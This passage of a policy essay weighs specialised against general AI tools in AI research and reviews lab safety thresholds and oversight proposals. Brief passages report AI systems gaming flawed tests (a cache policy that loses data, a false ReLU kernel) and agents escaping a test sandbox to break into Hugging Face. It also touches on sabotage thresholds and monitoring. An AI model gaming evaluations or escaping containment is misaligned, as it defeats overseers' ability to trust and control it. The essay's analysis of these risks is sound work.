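A company's growth is a poor measure of this loop, because it also depends on how many chips customers want to buy. Vinding's stronger argument is that if the world suddenly had a million times as many agents writing software, progress would soon depend on how fast people could produce hardware and energy. Speeding up AI would then require speeding up much of the economy. He notes that economic growth has accelerated sharply in the past, but thinks recent trends give some reason to doubt that it will do so again.

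A gradual change in tools can still cause a sudden change in speed. By Amdahl's law, tools that do 90 per cent of research tasks can speed research up at most tenfold, but tools that do 99 per cent can speed it up by up to a hundredfold. If machines take over research at a steady rate, most of the acceleration therefore comes near the end. Intel's engineers were still doing a large share of the work in 2010, so we can learn little from its history about what happens when that share is very small. Vinding's other bottlenecks would remain, because automating all research doesn't produce electricity or build factories.

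### Programming contests

Programming contests allow a fairly direct comparison of specialised and general systems, because the problems are hard and a computer can grade the answers. In the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), school students write programs to solve six problems worth 100 points each. They can earn partial credit by solving subtasks, and can submit up to 50 programs per problem.

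OpenAI entered the 2024 contest with a system called o1-ioi and described the results in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The company took its language model o1, trained it further on programming, and added a strategy that its engineers had designed by hand:

1. The engineers split each problem into its subtasks, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each one.
2. The model also wrote test inputs, and the system grouped together the programs that gave the same outputs.
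3. The system scored the groups with a learned judge and the available tests, with penalties that the engineers had tuned on earlier contests.
4. It submitted programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtasks.

The system scored 213 points, about the middle of the field. Fifty submissions chosen at random would have scored 156 on average, so the strategy added 57 points.

OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general-purpose model. It wrote about 1,000 programs for each problem, and the researchers submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation. It scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. During training, o3 had learned some of the engineers' tricks without being given them. For example, it often wrote a slow but simple program to check the answers of its faster one.

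Ratings from Codeforces, a contest website, show what each change contributed:

| System | Rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1 with extra training on programming | 1807 |
| The same, rejecting programs that fail public tests | 2092 |
| The same, with the full hand-built strategy | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

Specialisation added 541 points to o1, and the next general model added another 510. The strategy had no obvious use outside contests, but o3 also solved 22.8 percentage points more problems than o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults. (OpenAI has since said that this test no longer measures coding ability well, so the exact size of that gain is doubtful.)

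These results show that a later general model can overtake a specialised system within months. They don't show that specialisation is useless, because o3 was trained with far more computing power than o1, and OpenAI does not report how o3 would have done with the hand-built strategy. The o3 test also took place after the contest, although OpenAI checked that the problems were not in o3's training data.

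Nvidia's system is the best evidence on the other side. Ficek and colleagues ran it during the 2026 contest under the contestants' time and submission limits, without internet access. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. Nobody from the IOI supervised the run, and the system ran on as many as 760 GPUs at once.

The researchers started with general-purpose Nemotron models and trained them on solutions that other general models had written. They then used a loop called GenCorrect. In each round, the model writes 200 programs, and the system submits ten that differ from one another. The grader returns the points for each subtask, which the model uses in the next round. Five rounds use up the 50 submissions.

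The results on the 2025 problems separate the effect of training from the effect of the loop:

| Model | One attempt per problem | With GenCorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano, general | 130 | – |
| Nemotron Nano, specialised | 291 | 468 |
| Nemotron Ultra, general | 273 | – |
| Nemotron Ultra, specialised | 304 | 502 |
| GLM-5.2, general | 396 | – |

Specialised training more than doubled the score of the small model, Nano, and lifted it above the general version of Ultra, which uses about 18 times as many parameters for each token. Ultra gained much less, but it had less specialised training and started with much more of the necessary skill. When the researchers trained Ultra on solutions from GLM-5.2 instead, its single-attempt score rose to about 356, still below GLM-5.2's own score.

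The specialised Ultra model gained 198 points from GenCorrect and only 31 from specialised training. GenCorrect resembles o1-ioi's strategy, since both group similar programs and choose what to submit. Nvidia's system used such a method with a much stronger model and did better than any human contestant, although OpenAI's result had suggested that better models would make these methods unnecessary. A version of GLM-5.2 in the same loop might have done better still.

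Tailoring the system more closely to the 2026 contest seems to have added little. For the live run, Ficek and colleagues had the model write 1,000 programs in the last round and ranked them with extra tests. The ordinary version of the loop later averaged 521.72 over five runs on the same problems, and the live score was within the range of those runs, 495.0 to 545.8.

### Medicine, science and education

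In one of the larger recent comparisons, doctors preferred OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for clinicians, to three general models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, asked 149 American physicians to compare answers to 620 real questions from doctors, without telling them which system had written each answer.

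OpenEvidence beat GPT-5.5 on accuracy in 45.0 per cent of their comparisons, lost in 14.7 per cent and tied in the rest. Its wins exceeded its losses by an average of 24.7 percentage points across all three opponents. Its largest lead was 38.8 points, for source quality.

The questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, and the company sent out the surveys, so the test may have favoured its product. But OpenEvidence also led by 14.1 points on accuracy when Feng and colleagues used questions from HealthBench, a separate medical test. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account also preferred it, though less strongly. GPT-5.5's poor result may be partly due to answer length, because its answers were usually the shorter of the two and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate.

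Other medical comparisons favour general models. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which three general models beat two specialised clinical tools, including on real questions from clinicians. It also cites a test in which clinical agents were only modestly more accurate than the language models they were compared with, and in some settings used over ten times as many tokens.

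Many such comparisons set a small specialised model against a much larger general one, so size could explain the result. Two comparisons avoid this problem. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), a version of Llama 3.1 with extra medical training did worse on two tests of medical jargon than an ordinary version of the same size, and was more overconfident about specialist terms. *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026) found that two medical MedGemma models were no better than Gemma 3, the general model, at judging photographs of wounds. ChatGPT and Claude scored 72.5 and 62.1 per cent, higher than the specialised models.

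The evidence from science is less clear. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 24 general models averaged 37.3 per cent on questions about scientific experiments, and four science models averaged 25.0 per cent. The paper notes that the models also differed in size and training. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) controlled for some of these differences by comparing a very large general model, also called Intern-S1-Pro, with a biology model trained on the same underlying data. The general model scored 78.14 on a protein task and the biology model scored 2.57. But the general model was larger, and its developers had rewritten the data for it in more fluent language.

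Specialised models can also lose a lead quickly. *ELBench* (2026) tested two models adapted for education. Within months of the two models' release, general models had matched or passed their education scores through ordinary updates. The paper suggests that general models had already been trained on much of the relevant teaching material because it is public.

If that explanation is right, specialised training should help more with data that general models have rarely seen. Medical imaging provides some support. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialist models often did better on the kinds of image they were trained on, while general models were a good alternative for rare kinds. A little extra training often changed which model performed better.

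Together, these results support Ngo's claim that tasks share many abilities, because broad training often helps more than narrow training. They don't test Gwern's claim about agents, because most of the systems only answered questions. They also don't test Drexler's full proposal, in which many specialised services work together. The strongest specialised results came from Nvidia's contest system and OpenEvidence, and most of Nvidia's gain came from the loop around the model.

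### General-purpose models in narrow roles

Drexler reconsidered his report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and he admitted that he had not foreseen anything like language models, a single general technology that could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He still thought his model of AI services described the world well, because developers were adapting language models to particular jobs, and their broad abilities made that easier.

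He conceded more about agents. In 2019 he had argued that a single general system would have to contain all the complexity of the separate tools. Language models then learned many abilities together in one system, and he accepted that this weakened his argument considerably, though not decisively. He also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had believed, but he still knew of no convincing argument that they would be more valuable than a combination of task-focused systems.

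This version of the theory is harder to test than the original. If a general-purpose model with a specific job counts as a service, almost any success of general models fits the theory. Ngo had already complained in 2019 that the idea of a "service" was too vague to apply to much more powerful AI.

It is more informative to look at the parts of a system separately. AlphaEvolve's search for faster kernels has parts of both kinds:

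| Part | How general it is |
|---|---|
| Goal and evaluator | Narrow: they measure the speed and correctness of one kind of kernel |
| Code that the search may change | Narrow: people mark it in advance |
| Search program | Reusable for any problem with an automatic score |
| Language model | General: the same model can write essays or answer medical questions |
| Finished kernel | Narrow: it is ordinary code and contains no AI |

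The language model is often the easiest part to replace. *CodeEvolve*, which describes an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, tested four other language models in that system without rewriting the prompts. Three beat AlphaEvolve's published result on a mathematical problem within the normal budget, and the fourth, a small open model, did so after 50 more rounds.

The narrow parts, such as the search space and the evaluator, take more work to replace and can matter more than the search method. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* found that simple and complex searches did about equally well on mathematical problems when they had the same search space, while a larger space improved the results of both. A poor evaluator can also lead to poor results even with a good model. When the researchers searched for ways to organise language-model agents, the test scores varied so much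 by chance that every automated method chose a worse design than a simple majority vote.

Better general-purpose models can improve many of these tools at once, including those for kernels, circuits and mathematics. A better kernel evaluator helps only with kernels, unless the kernels it selects speed up the training of the next general model. Even specialised kernel writers such as Makora's depend on what a general model has learned, so much of the recent progress in narrow tools has come from better general-purpose models.

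## What it means for oversight and safety rules

AI companies usually test one model at a time for dangerous abilities, including the ability to do AI research. These tests can miss a speed-up that comes from several tools used together. Suppose a 100-day project has five stages of equal length, and a different tool makes each stage 1.5 times as fast. Each tool alone saves 6.7 days and speeds up the whole project by about 7 per cent, but all five together save 33 days and speed it up by 50 per cent. A reviewer who tested the tools separately and looked for gains above 10 per cent would miss the combined speed-up.

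Testing a language model on its own has a similar weakness, because it misses gains from the software built around the model. In Makora's kernel tests, for example, the full search agent beat the compiler far more often than a single attempt by GPT-5 did. Tests of language models also don't measure improvements in chip-placement programs or image labels. Measuring how fast AI as a whole improves would capture all of these gains, but only after the speed-up had begun.

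### Thresholds at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The three companies use both kinds of measure in their safety frameworks, which set out the AI abilities that call for stronger protection. The current versions are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026).

| | Ability that crosses a threshold | Speed that crosses a threshold | Who decides | What follows |
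|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: as useful as a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: better than human research scientists | Critical: a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
| Anthropic | Could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Twice the normal rate of AI progress, plausibly because of automation | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | Closer monitoring, security projects and public risk reports, with delays in some circumstances |
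| Google | Could replace any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Progress substantially faster than in the past | An internal governance body | Stronger security, and a written safety case before release or high-risk internal use |

OpenAI's example of Critical speed is a generation of progress in four weeks, sustained for several months. This is about five times the 2024 pace, which the example implies was about 20 weeks per generation. The warning would come very late, because a company whose research had become three times as fast would still be below the speed threshold, although it might already have reached one of the ability thresholds.

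Anthropic's threshold is lower but still hard to reach. In its example, training computing and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. If computing still triples, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient. In the earlier research model, where labour has a third of the weight, AI would have to make researchers 27 times as productive to achieve that. If it made them four times as productive, the combined gain would be about 17-fold, and progress would be only 29 per cent faster than normal.

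The wording has also changed several times. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy page that readers could have taken an earlier version to mean doubling researchers' productivity, when it meant doubling the progress of AI itself. In July the company added that steady or slowing progress would not cross the threshold, even if AI tools had made that progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic admits that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". The July change makes sense because the threshold is meant to detect accelerating growth, but people could come to depend on AI for most of their research without crossing it. A separate threshold, on whether AI systems could sabotage the training of their successors, covers part of that problem.

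Google comes closest to addressing many tools together. It expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows". As evidence, it may use both tests of models and its own progress in speeding up research. It concludes that a stolen model would be less useful without the surrounding system, so it recommends less costly security for acceleration than for full automation. But it gives no number for "substantially" faster progress, and it does not require a safety case for further development of a model that crosses either threshold.

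Insiders make the main decisions at all three companies. Anthropic must get an outside review if a risk report covers a model above the research threshold and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request one. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of Google's rules, criticises the limited role they give outsiders. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* makes a similar complaint about OpenAI, noting that outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement.

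None of the three promises to stop unconditionally when research accelerates. Anthropic commits to delaying development if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all competitors with similar models have strong protections that it has not matched. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company will pursue its own safety goals at the research threshold whatever its competitors do, but those goals do not include a pause.

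OpenAI's rules are likely to change soon. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its framework, but OpenAI had apparently published no replacement by early December. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described separate safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

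### Drexler on human oversight

Drexler argues that human oversight need not slow basic AI research. He separates this research, which develops algorithms and components, from applications that affect the world. In basic research, automated systems can propose, test and revise ideas without a person approving every step. People set the goals and decide which results to apply. They can take their time over risky applications while the research continues.

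Drexler says AI services could still make dangerous general agents easier to build, give more power to people who want to cause harm, and speed up the development of harmful applications. The first risk is a problem for his separation of research from applications, because a method for building such an agent could be dangerous as soon as someone discovers it.

Some of the earlier cases support his claim about speed. Google's engineers did not have to watch AlphaEvolve search for a better way to assign jobs to machines, because they could read and check the rule it found afterwards.

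In image segmentation, by contrast, people worked inside the loop and slowed it down. AI checkers roughly doubled the speed of labelling for SAM 3, but human-checked data still improved the model more than fully automatic data did, so removing people entirely would have lowered the quality of the data.

People outside the loop also have to do more than set goals and approve applications. ArchAgent's data-losing cache policy and GPT-5.5's false ReLU kernel both scored well by exploiting flaws in the tests. Both faults arose in basic research, and researchers had to examine the results and the tests to find them. As the search gets faster, such checks take up a growing share of the time, as human approval of trades does in Gwern's example.

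The separation between research and applications is weakest for general agents that can act on other computers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had released these agents as a product. The break-in showed that a system can affect the world while it is still being tested, although it did not involve AI improving itself.

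OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and monitors all internal use that involves tools. It acknowledges that its new requirements slow model releases. Constantin estimates the monitoring's computing overhead at about 20 per cent. If that means monitoring uses 20 units of computing for every 100 used for research, a fixed number of chips can do about 17 per cent less research. A narrow program that can only move components around a simulated chip should need far less monitoring, so Drexler's claim holds better for such tools than for general agents.

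### Aguirre's proposal to stop short of AGI

If narrow tools are easier to control, governments could encourage them and restrict more general systems. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a version of this in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He wants to prevent the development of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He would allow "Tool AI", which can include both narrow systems and general-purpose models about as capable as people, as long as people can reliably control it.

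Aguirre gives AI's feedback into its own development as one reason to act soon. He writes that AI already contributes more and more to its own improvement, and he expects progress to run away once AI systems are as good at AI research as human researchers. He thinks this process has arguably begun.

He proposes four kinds of limit:

- **Accounting:** companies would measure and report the computing they use to train and run AI.
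- **Caps:** laws and features built into AI chips would limit how much computing a system could use for training and how fast it could run.
- **Liability:** developers of highly autonomous, general and intelligent systems would be liable for harm even if they had not been careless, while makers of more limited systems would have some protection.
- **Tiers:** developers of the most dangerous systems would have to guarantee safety and control before building them, with lighter rules for narrower or weaker systems.

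Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps on computing because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips. Models such as SAM and AlphaFold used far less computing than the largest language models, so a cap aimed at those language models could still allow much narrow AI.

Better narrow tools also speed up the development of general systems. How much this weakens a cap on the total number of calculations depends on the tool. A faster kernel or chip performs the same calculations in less time, so the cap still limits what developers can build. A better training method needs fewer calculations, so developers can build a more capable model under the same cap.

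Suppose a government caps training at 10²⁶ calculations, the upper end of Aguirre's estimate for leading models when he wrote. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, then after four years a training run at the cap will achieve what would have required 81 times as much computing at the start. To keep the same limit on ability, the government would have to lower the cap to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ calculations. It would also have to notice the improvement, which may be hard if companies keep their methods secret.

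Aguirre acknowledges that better algorithms and data can reduce the need for computing. His other proposals, liability and tiers, best answer this objection to a cap because they depend on what a system can do and would still apply after training needed less computing. A cap might also slow the discovery of better algorithms if researchers need large experiments to find them, but current evidence doesn't show how much they do. Aguirre adds that good tools could help people govern more powerful AI.

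This reply is reasonable, but officials can count calculations more easily than they can measure autonomy or generality, so rules based on those two properties would last longest but be the hardest to apply. In Drexler's model, many narrow services might also together do what a general system does. A cap on each model's training would not cover such a collection, and a cap on operation would cover it only if officials counted all the services as one system.

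### Indicators for the whole process

Regulators could get earlier warning by tracking AI development as a whole. These measurements would cover different parts of it:

| Indicator | What it could reveal | What could mislead | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of training a model to a fixed score | Combined gains from kernels, chips, data and algorithms | Falling chip prices, or tuning to the test | AI labs, with outside auditors |
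| Time between comparable model generations | Faster development overall | Delayed releases, or more staff and chips | AI labs, with evaluators who can see internal models |
| Confirmed improvements per unit of research computing | Rising or falling returns to research | Labs counting many tiny changes separately | AI labs, with outsiders repeating a sample |
| Human hours per adopted improvement | How much research still depends on people | People approving work they have not understood | AI labs and independent evaluators |
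| Time from a chip's specification to its use | Faster hardware cycles | Simpler designs, or factory delays | Chip designers and manufacturers |

The first indicator depends on the unit of measurement. AlphaEvolve's kernel shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent without changing the calculations, so a regulator would detect the gain by counting hours of chip use but not by counting calculations. Reporting both figures would help separate gains due to better algorithms from those due to faster kernels and chips.

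Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed perplexity as one shared measure of progress. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), the logarithm of perplexity on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.5, which is the equivalent number of equally likely tokens each model was choosing among. Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measures because labs use different data and because later training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured after the first stage.

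OpenAI built on this idea in a proposal on 30 November. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that labs would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each agreed level of ability. The first requirement would be good enough monitoring of the model's behaviour. The limits would apply to an AI's abilities however quickly it gained them, so a lab would not have to prove that automation had caused the progress.

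Time between generations is simpler to understand, but public release dates measure it poorly. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons, which lengthened the gap between public releases even though the company already had the model. An evaluator would need to know when each internal version first reached a fixed standard and how much computing and labour went into it.

Those records would also help identify what caused a speed-up. Exame reports that Pachocki attributes OpenAI's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation. Outsiders can't check this without data on the company's staff, experiments and use of AI.

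In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and should wait until it is safe. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes plans for shared measures of progress towards self-improvement and for human-oversight rules that would trigger an immediate review. OpenAI wants to build on the network of national AI safety institutes, but without a licensing system or compulsory checks before release.

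The institutes could define the measurements and compare results across companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside the labs, and they could check the underlying records. Chip companies, software vendors and open-source programmers also build many of the tools in this loop, so an institute would need their data as well as the labs' to tell whether the whole process was speeding up.
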